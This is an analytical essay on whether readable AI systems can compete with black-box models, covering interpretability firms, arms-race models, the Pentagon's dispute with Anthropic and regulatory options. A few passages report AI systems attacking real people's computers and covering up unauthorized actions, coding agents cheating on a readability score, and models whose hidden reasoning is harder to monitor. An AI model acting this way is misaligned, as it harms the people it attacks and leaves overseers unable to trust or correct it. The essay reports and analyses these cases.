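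Goodfire's best-documented recent client is OpenAI, a frontier laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff investigated the cause. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its earlier valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

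On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models. Goodfire's researchers are to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

OpenAI's interest is good evidence that understanding a model can be worth a great deal of money to a company that sells a black-box model and wants to stop it from misbehaving. Backers have been far less willing to fund replacing such models with readable ones. Segerie and Gédéon sought a grant for Constructability, but the project did not get funded.

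Guide Labs comes closer to selling a readable system. It says it wants a doctor to understand why a language model reached a diagnosis, and a loan officer to check whether one relied on gender or race. The company released a language model in February 2026. Its paper, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace each piece of text it generates to recognisable concepts and to its training data. A separate paper, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

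Steerling-8B splits each prediction into contributions:

prediction = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

Adebayo (2024), who runs Guide Labs, reports in an updated version of *Interpretable Intelligence* that Steerling-8B uses about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in the training data and another 100,000 that the model formed during training. A loan officer could in principle see that the concept for gender contributed nothing to a refusal. But a neural network with eight billion parameters still determines how strongly each concept applies, so the officer might see that "unreliable" counted heavily against an applicant without learning why the network applied it. Steerling-8B is therefore more readable than an ordinary language model but is not a transparent artifact. X's feed similarly uses a readable formula to combine numbers from a network nobody can follow.

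A forum comment on *Steerling-8B* also suggests that training a model to match human labels might make it look readable even if the labelled concepts have little effect on its output. Guide Labs reports that suppressing certain concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, which partly answers this doubt because the drop would be hard to explain if those concepts had no effect. The remaining 29% suggests that much of the harmful behaviour had other causes, or that the suppression was incomplete.

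The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), puts Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so readability may not account for the whole gap. Leike thought that even a performance gap of that size might drive customers away, but in the traffic that Nagle and Yue studied, open models with a similar gap won some of the usage by charging much less. Steerling-8B's gap to frontier models, which are much larger, is surely wider.

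Anyone can download Steerling-8B's weights and code, so Guide Labs has to earn its income from something other than selling them. Adebayo's essay doesn't mention any paying customers.

### When an explanation is good enough to sell

Guide Labs and Goodfire disagree about whether tools can explain an ordinary network after training. Adebayo compares the attempt to reading tea leaves. He describes a test in which researchers broke an image-recognition model by replacing its last layer with random numbers, then applied fifteen common methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model. The methods still produced plausible highlights. He also cites work on sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Anthropic's 30 million features, in which features from a randomly set version scored as well on several tests as features from a trained one.

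Adebayo sells the alternative, so he has a reason to stress these failures. Even if he is right, the failures may not help his sales, because buyers cannot tell from a convincing explanation whether it is faithful. Suppose a bank would pay $100,000 extra for explanations it can rely on, but believes that only half the products that promise them deliver. It will pay about $50,000 extra for any of them. If a truly readable product costs $70,000 more to make, the extra $50,000 does not cover its maker's added cost, while a vendor with a cheap post-hoc tool still profits. Independent tests like the one with random numbers could help buyers tell the products apart.

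Some researchers think inspection will improve a great deal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports on Nick Cammarata, who reexamined an old image model containing a neuron that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such neurons as signs of hopeless complexity. Cammarata found that this one responded to a V shape that cars and cats share. He now believes that much of the apparent complexity of neural networks comes from misreading them. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

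If Cammarata is right, frontier models might stop being black boxes, and a deployer could have both transparency and the strongest performance. If Hilton is right, such models are a long way off, but weaker tools could still reduce demand for artifacts. A lender, for example, needs an explanation that its regulator accepts, which may require far less than fully understanding the model. Buyers who need to know before deployment what a system will do in every case are the least likely to accept a substitute. A program of thirty rules can give them that knowledge, but they can't get it from an account of past decisions because new cases may differ.

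### Whether competition rewards readable models

Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, is more hopeful about competition in general. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful reasons to build better safety tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results. He quotes Leike, now head of alignment at Anthropic, as saying that this gave researchers "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score they can keep trying to improve.

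By this measure, misbehaviour fell sharply at Anthropic during 2025, and Rinehart says that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. He calls xAI "a different story altogether" and acknowledges that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

The falling scores show that companies can improve how their models behave while competing hard, but they don't show that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competition without the same improvement. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on Anthropic, similarly argues that the safety policies rival laboratories adopted could reflect shared pressure from regulators as much as any race to the top. Serious failures have also occurred since Rinehart wrote. Lindsey's December update mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

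Competition could reward good behaviour without rewarding readability. Petri tests a model from the outside, so an opaque model and a readable one that gave the same answers would receive the same score. A good score gives customers a reason to trust the opaque model without looking inside it. Better audits of behaviour may therefore compete with readable models, much as post-hoc explanations do.

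This could change if audits that don't look inside the model become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found its newer model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Developers would then have more reason to look inside their models. Judging by OpenAI's approach to Goodfire, they would probably buy inspection tools before considering selling a simpler model.

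Rinehart thinks competition has favoured well-behaved systems. For it to favour readable ones in the same way, buyers would also need a measure of readability that vendors could not easily game. Such a measure is hard to design. Singh and colleagues devised a readability score, and some of their own coding agents cheated on it.

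## Whether states and armed forces would accept weaker transparent systems

The argument that competition pushes deployers back to black-box models looks strongest for states, because an armed force that keeps a slightly weaker model may fear losing a war, while a bank that does so may lose some customers. But states also have reasons for caution that firms lack, and much of their work has nothing to do with war.

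### How a state's choice differs from a firm's

A firm mostly cares about its own profit, while a state may care more about its lead over a rival. Suppose a black-box model adds 10 points to a state's military strength, but the added danger takes 4 points from both it and its rival, because a false alarm on either side could start a war. If both states switch and each values its own strength regardless of its rival's, each gains 10 points and loses 8, for a net gain of 2. If each values its lead instead, the gains in strength cancel out and each ends up 8 points worse off.

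In both cases, a state that switches gains 6 points whatever its rival does, so caring about relative strength doesn't make switching more tempting in this example. But it does make the outcome worse when both states switch, which gives them more reason to want an agreement. Switching becomes more tempting if the two are competing for a single prize, because a stronger system then also lowers the rival's chance of winning it.

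Agreements between states are also harder to enforce than contracts between firms. A firm can sue a partner for breach, but a state has to detect the breach itself, despite military secrecy, and respond with its own sanctions or threats.

An enemy who obtains a transparent system can probably find its weaknesses sooner than those of a neural network. Suppose an air-defence program ignores anything slower than 100 kilometres an hour so that it won't fire at birds. The enemy can read that rule and build a slower drone. A stolen neural network contains no readable rule like this, but the enemy can run it and search automatically for inputs that fool it. If the owner learns of the theft, it can also probably repair the transparent system sooner.

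States have some reason to accept weaker transparent systems, because commanders need to know what their systems will do and a state suffers from its own accidents. But history suggests that the risk of accidents often doesn't deter them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, note that aviation accidents in the United States killed over 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rushed from biplanes to jets. President Eisenhower later let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

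### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues built a model of two states racing to use a risky new technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the model as combining a nuclear arms race, where power brings a risk of catastrophe, with a patent race, where progress is uncertain and moving first brings an advantage.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e, the enmity between the states, lies between 0 and 1. A disaster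 gives both states −1, which is worse than losing.

The weaker version corresponds roughly to a transparent artifact. In the table's example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The first two columns give the chance that one use by a level-2 state causes a disaster. Where several outcomes are stable, the table shows the least dangerous, as Stafford and colleagues do. In the last row, the weaker version is safer than in their example.

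| Risk of the stronger version | Risk of the weaker version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 5% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 16% | 5% | Each uses the most powerful version it can build | 17% |
| 6% | 5% | Each uses the most powerful version it can build | 6% |
| 16% | 1% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits; both use the weaker version if they draw level | 2% |

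Cutting the stronger version's risk from 22% to 16% makes a disaster four times as likely, because both states no longer hold back from deploying it. Even a cut to 6% leaves them in more danger than they were at 22%. Better tools for inspecting black-box models could increase the danger in the same way if they made the models safe enough to tempt armed forces to use them but not safe enough to rely on.

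The last row is more encouraging for artifacts. The stronger version's risk is still 16%, but neither state uses it because the weaker version is safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it instead. This works less well between bitter enemies, because as e rises, the stronger version has to be more dangerous before either state gives it up.

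The state that is behind can be the more reckless one. If it hates losing and still has a fair chance of winning with its less advanced technology, it may use that technology before it is safe. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, so it becomes more careful. A state too far behind to win doesn't try to. In the race experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han also found signs that players took more risks after falling behind. A government that wanted its rival to keep readable systems might therefore benefit from helping it build better ones, though few governments would help an enemy this way.

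The model covers a single technology that can decide a rivalry. It may apply to systems that could find an enemy's nuclear weapons, but we can learn little from it about software that schedules truck repairs.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask whether states take fewer risks when they know how capable their rivals are. The model extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which performance is capability minus safety and the better performer always wins. Here, a better performance only improves the odds. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

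e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case where m is infinite.

Knowing each other's capabilities can make states either more or less careful about safety. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would change little, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. In the main example, where enmity is high, the second effect is larger only when m is above about 6. Below that, the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

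The historical evidence for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Yet by their own account, this discovery did not end the build-up, and the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

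In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When armed forces deploy AI systems, either side's systems can fail, and one extension of the model accounts for this. If both sides contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, a state that knows neither side's capability chooses 45% less safety in the extension than in the basic model, unless it would still choose the maximum. This is because each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

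### What the American military asks for

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last substantially rewritten in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for controls that a trained operator can understand. A weapon guided by a neural network can meet these conditions if it performs predictably in tests.

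The military's research agency, DARPA, also funded research on explanations through a programme called Explainable AI, which involved about a dozen research teams and ran from 2017 to 2021. According to the programme's own review, users preferred decisions that came with explanations. The explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and they improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that people needed help. Explanations that took too much effort to follow could make performance worse.

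DARPA had started from the assumption, shown in the chart Rudin criticised, that better-performing models are harder to explain. By the end, the programme's managers reported some evidence that training a model to explain itself can improve its performance. But many of the teams worked on explaining neural networks rather than replacing them, and the programme's main legacy was research and free software tools.

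Current policy puts speed first. In January 2026, the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive it. The Pentagon had already launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to its three million staff.

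The strategy assumes that being faster makes a military safer. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the official in charge of Pentagon research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the wider claim that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. In the models above, racing can leave even the winner less secure, because a disaster harms both sides.

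### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much the Pentagon minds that a model is opaque. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and that in the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it believed Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

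In March 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In a memo supporting the decision, Michael wrote that the Pentagon would otherwise have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

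The same concern came up in a second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a government lawyer warned of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of". Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". In September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

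A transparent system would answer much of this concern, because the Pentagon could read every line and find any hidden restriction before using it. But the Pentagon looked for other suppliers of black-box models, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put Grok, xAI's language model, on classified and unclassified networks. In this dispute, the Pentagon treated opacity as a reason to distrust a particular supplier, but not as a reason to accept a weaker system.

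No transparent artifact could have done everything the Pentagon wanted from Claude, so the generality gap probably mattered more than the accuracy gap. The need for upgrades also made opacity harder to manage. Anthropic pointed out that a model does not change once a customer is running it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon has to test each new version from the start because it is another black box, whereas an engineer who updates a program can show exactly which lines changed.

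The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it by about April, weeks after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

The law remains unsettled. In August, the district court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court upheld another under a different statute. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Neither ruling decides whether the military should prefer readable systems.

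### What China and Europe say

In United Nations talks, China has called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they have every feature on a list. The list includes the lack of any way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn on its own and exceed what people expect of it. A black-box model with an off switch and no learning in the field would fall outside that definition. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. However, its 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms, meaning ones that rely on AI.

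European documents say more about understanding AI systems. NATO's 2021 principles call for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Britain's defence ministry wrote in 2022 that staff must understand the systems they work with, but that complete transparency is neither desirable nor practical. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

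None of these documents requires an armed force to choose a readable system over a stronger opaque one. They call for human control and enough understanding to use a system properly, which an armed force can try to provide with training, tests and post-hoc explanations. The documents are public, and secret programmes may follow looser or stricter rules.

### Governments as buyers and administrators

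A government could favour readable systems by paying more for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI, especially where mistakes are serious. An agency comparing systems would then count its lack of understanding of a system among that system's drawbacks.

Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $8 million or an equally capable readable one for $10 million. If it thinks the opaque system has a 5% chance of a $60 million failure that someone inspecting a readable system would have caught, the expected loss of $3 million raises the opaque system's cost to $11 million, and the agency buys the readable one. If it puts the chance at 2%, the opaque system's cost is only $9.2 million, and the agency buys that instead. The choice depends on a probability that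 nobody knows how to estimate well, and according to the memo, ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult.

The proposal would not necessarily help artifacts. The memo is mainly about understanding how advanced neural networks work internally, so a frontier model with good inspection tools might earn the preference. The memo names no agency that already buys this way. The Pentagon's January strategy adds the condition "any lawful use" to AI contracts, according to Defense One (2026).

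The memo also quotes a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems that prove unpredictable. The Pentagon's experience so far suggests otherwise, since it widely adopted language models while their workings remained opaque. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened to ban it.

Civil agencies are under much less competitive pressure. A tax office has no foreign rival that gains when its software is slightly less accurate, and it has to answer to courts and voters. After Trump's order in February, the Treasury, the health department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days. Most would probably have replaced it with another black-box model, but the speed of the change suggests they could do without the best available model, at least for a while.

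Courts can also make readability a condition of using an algorithm. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how an algorithm reached a decision about them. Officials may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can rewrite its own rules without their control. An artifact easily meets this standard, but a language model that decided benefit claims by itself probably could not.

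A court in The Hague reached a similar result in 2020 when it stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret, partly because people who knew how it worked might change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. An army has the same worry about an enemy learning its air-defence rules. But a welfare office has to justify itself to the people it investigates. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated their right to privacy because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

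## What rules and verification could hold firms to transparent systems

The French and Dutch rulings bind governments, but few laws stop a private firm from replacing a readable system with an opaque one. The argument's fifth premise is that no rule or agreement will. Passing a rule wouldn't by itself refute that premise, because a firm that can profit by breaking the rule may well do so.

### How large a penalty has to be

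Let G be what a deployer gains in a year by switching back to a black-box model, d the chance that someone detects the switch that year, and F the penalty. The rule deters the switch if

d × F > G.

The lender in the earlier examples, with 100,000 applications a year, would gain $1 million by using a black-box model that avoids one mistake per thousand. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million if the lender expects a 50% chance of being caught, $10 million if it expects 10%, and $50 million if it expects 2%. Many lenders could not pay $50 million. A firm worth $5 million can lose no more than that, so only a detection rate above 20% would deter it.

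The lender's own estimate of d is the one that counts. A regulator that improves its inspections in secret deters nobody.

In the two-firm game, each firm did whatever the other did when risk fell within a certain range. In that range, a weak rule is enough because it only has to convince each firm that its rival will comply.

### What models of regulated races find

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) added detection to their model of a race between AI developers. In each round, others may discover a developer's unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing for that round. If developers earn most of their money round by round, a high enough chance of detection makes unsafe work rare. But if the winner gets a huge prize, losing one round's income hardly matters, and Han and colleagues confirmed in their 2020 model that this penalty does not change the outcome.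 Most deployers earn their money quarter by quarter, so ordinary fines may work better on them than on frontier laboratories.

In the 2019 model, a rule can also do harm. In the earlier example with a large prize, it makes developers better off only if the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the rule stops them from taking a risk that is worthwhile for the group. Above 78%, they choose safety even without the rule.

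That calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses. If each disaster also harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, the lower limit falls from 33% to 17%. The comparable mistake for a deployer would be a rule that keeps a readable system in a hospital where an opaque one would miss fewer tumours.

In the 2020 model, developers police one another. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share data, but it also slows itself down. Such sanctions can make unsafe work much rarer where it does harm. If they slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, they also suppress risks worth taking. Rewards for safe rivals avoid this problem but are usually weaker. If a reward speeds up a rival by 1 and slows the giver by 0.5, the level of risk at which safe developers gain the advantage falls from 78% to 67%. Developers that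 accept rewards without giving any do better still, so givers stay rare. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that strong sanctions suit technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft.

How well sanctions work also depends on who inspects the companies. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to inspect AI companies. A regulator can spend 1 unit on good inspection tools, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and catch none. The companies see this choice before deciding how to behave.

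Paying regulators 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Companies behave well under a good regulator, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested, while a careless regulator loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator the 1.2 units and taking the money back if an unsafe company slips past. A good regulator of well-behaved companies then earns 0.2 units, and a careless one earns nothing.

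In the main example, a detection rate of about 60% works best, because a higher rate also deters risks worth taking. The scheme requires the government to discover some of the failures its regulators miss. Discovering them is difficult for frontier models but could be fairly easy for transparent artifacts.

### Checking a program by running it again

Customers and rivals see a lender's decisions but not the system behind them. An inspector with access to the lender's records can check which system made the decisions, because most artifacts are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The lender deposits a copy of its program with the regulator and records the inputs and outcome of every application. The inspector draws a random sample, runs the deposited program on the same inputs and compares the results. If the program approves someone whom the lender refused,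 the refusal came from something other than that program.

If the substitute disagrees with the program on a share δ of cases, a sample of k cases contains at least one mismatch with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^k.

A black-box model can improve the lender's decisions only by changing some of them. To avoid one mistake per thousand applications, it must produce a different decision from the transparent program at least once per thousand, and a sample of 3,000 would then reveal a mismatch 95% of the time. A short program takes almost no compute to run, so the regulator could check all 100,000 applications and expect at least 100 mismatches. With the probability of detection, d, close to 1, a fine only slightly larger than the lender's gain would be enough to deter cheating.

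This works only if the lender records its inputs truthfully. A lender could let an opaque model decide and then alter the recorded inputs, say by lowering an applicant's income, until the deposited program produced the same decision. To make this harder, the regulator could compare some inputs with a credit bureau's files, or require the lender to send applicants a copy of what it recorded about them. The lender also has to record anything that changes between runs, such as random numbers or exchange rates.

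A regulator could rerun a black-box model too, if it had the model's weights and exact settings, although small rounding differences between computers can change a language model's output. If the new output matched the original, the regulator would know which model made the decision but not why the model made it.

### What rerunning misses

An opaque model can supply the inputs to a readable program. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and assigns a "stability rating" from 1 to 10, which a scorecard then uses to refuse the applicant. Every rerun of the scorecard would reproduce the refusal, even though the language model's rating largely determined it. X's feed would pass the same check, because its formula is readable even though the probabilities it uses come from an opaque model.

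A model can also act after the program has made a decision, by recommending which refusals an employee should reverse. An inspector would have to trace every input to its source and follow every decision until it took effect, which is far more work than rerunning a program. Banning all inputs from black-box models would be simpler, but it would rule out useful hybrids, such as the invoice program that calls a model only to read bad scans. A regulator might instead let models extract facts that someone can verify, such as the total on an invoice, and forbid them to supply judgements.

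Rerunning a program also can't show that anyone has read it. Suppose a coding model rewrites a lender's 20,000-line program every night and the lender deposits each version. At five seconds a line, one version takes about 28 hours to read, so four people reading full time could barely keep up. Without those readers, the lender is using a frontier model's latest judgement to decide each day's loans, even though every line is open to inspection. If the model wrote a new program for every applicant, using it to write the programs would hardly differ from using it to decide the loans directly.

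A regulator could require firms to wait a month between depositing a version and using it, with an exception for urgent repairs. This rule would suit a scorecard better than a search engine, whose engineers may need to correct a scandalous result the same day. Reviewers could save time by reading only the changed lines, but a small change can alter what the unchanged lines do.

Finally, a firm could deposit a program that nobody can follow, such as a million lines that reproduce a black-box model's answers. The rule therefore needs a readability standard, and firms with money at stake would probably look for ways around any automatic test.

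### Four ways to reduce the gain from switching

A government can require readable systems, make firms pay for the harm they cause, or leave the matter to insurers and voluntary promises. The table applies each option to the lender that would gain $1 million a year by switching. The probabilities and amounts are illustrative.

| Measure | Expected yearly cost of switching | What remains of the gain |
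|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 10% chance of a $15 million fine: $1.5 million | A loss of $0.5 million |
| Liability | 2% added chance of $30 million in harm, half of which victims recover: $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Insurance | A higher premium: $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Voluntary pledge | 2% chance of exposure, which costs $5 million in business: $0.1 million | $0.9 million |

The mandate costs the lender the same whether or not the opaque model does any harm. It is the most reliable of the four at keeping artifacts in use, but also the most likely to block a switch that would have helped people. A mandate can also fail to stop lenders from using opaque models. For example, the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit costs a lender little if a post-hoc explanation satisfies it.

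Liability leaves the choice to the lender. Even if it had to compensate victims in full, switching would cost it $0.6 million and it would still switch, which may be the right result if the gain exceeds the harm. But victims have to prove what went wrong, and that is harder with an opaque model. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting courts presume in some cases that an AI company's fault had caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

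Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. If the premium is the same for readable and black-box systems, the insurer bears the added risk and the lender has less reason to care which it uses. If readable systems get a discount, the insurer needs to know which system is in use, and could enforce transparency without any new law by making regular reruns a condition of the policy.

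A firm that breaks a pledge risks only the business it would lose if customers found out. A joint pledge could help where each firm is willing to forgo black-box models if the others do, but competition law complicates such agreements. Gan distinguishes common safety standards from agreements on prices or output, and a court might see a promise by rival lenders to keep a less accurate model as an agreement not to compete on quality.

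### What governments have done so far

The most prominent recent measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Each company promises four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

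Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, so F is zero apart from any damage to the company's reputation. That damage is less likely because the companies do not have to publish the audit results. In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up.

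Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to settle control standards and board reviews in January. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. None of the four layers concerns what deployers use, and an auditor could approve a model after testing only its behaviour.

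Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration already operates "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

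As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these bills regulate frontier models and give no preference to readable systems. They could still indirectly affect deployers, who can't switch to a model that the government has kept off the market. A company might be able to use such a model in-house to write artifacts, roughly as Segerie and Gédéon proposed. The SAFE AI Act could prevent that too, because its evaluators would also test models before internal use.

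The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would probably pass some of that cost on to deployers, which would reduce the gain from switching. If courts did not count a program's mistakes as actions of the model that wrote it, selling design work would also become less risky for developers than selling models for deployment.

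American policy has supported readability mainly as a subject for research. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for work on interpretability but also says the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating deployers. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants, to keep automatic logs and to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. An inspector would need these logs to rerun the system. But the Act does not require a readable system, and a well-documented black-box model can probably comply.

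Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed were not ready and some countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. It also wanted to reduce companies' costs.

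Firms that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. If the Act banned switching to an opaque system, a €15 million fine would deter a lender that gained €1 million a year from the switch once the chance of detection passed 6.7%. European law therefore has penalties large enough to deter many deployers, but no rule applies them to the choice between a readable and an opaque system.

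### Moving away, and protecting incumbents

A strict rule may drive work elsewhere. In 1981, Citibank moved its credit card business from New York to South Dakota, which had just abolished its limit on interest rates. Federal law let a bank charge customers across the country the rates allowed in its home state, so New York's limit no longer applied to the rates Citibank charged New Yorkers.

If moving out of the rule's reach costs our lender $3 million and lets it use a black-box model worth $1 million a year, the move pays for itself in three years. Raising the fine from $15 million to $50 million would not prevent this, because a lender that has left doesn't pay it. The rule keeps lenders on transparent models only if breaking it and moving away would each cost more than switching to a black-box model is worth.

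A rule avoids this problem if it applies based on where the customer lives. The AI Act covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a bank cannot escape it by moving its computers to Singapore. But computers abroad are harder to inspect, so d may fall even though the law still applies. A foreign contractor might also return only a list of approved applicants, so the rule has to make the lender that buys the list responsible for how the contractor produced it.

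Firms can more easily move work away from rules that require readable models when the product doesn't show how it was made. A company that uses an opaque model to design toys or trade shares can do so from almost anywhere and still compete in the same markets. These rules are therefore more likely to last in lending, hiring and public benefits than in design or trading.

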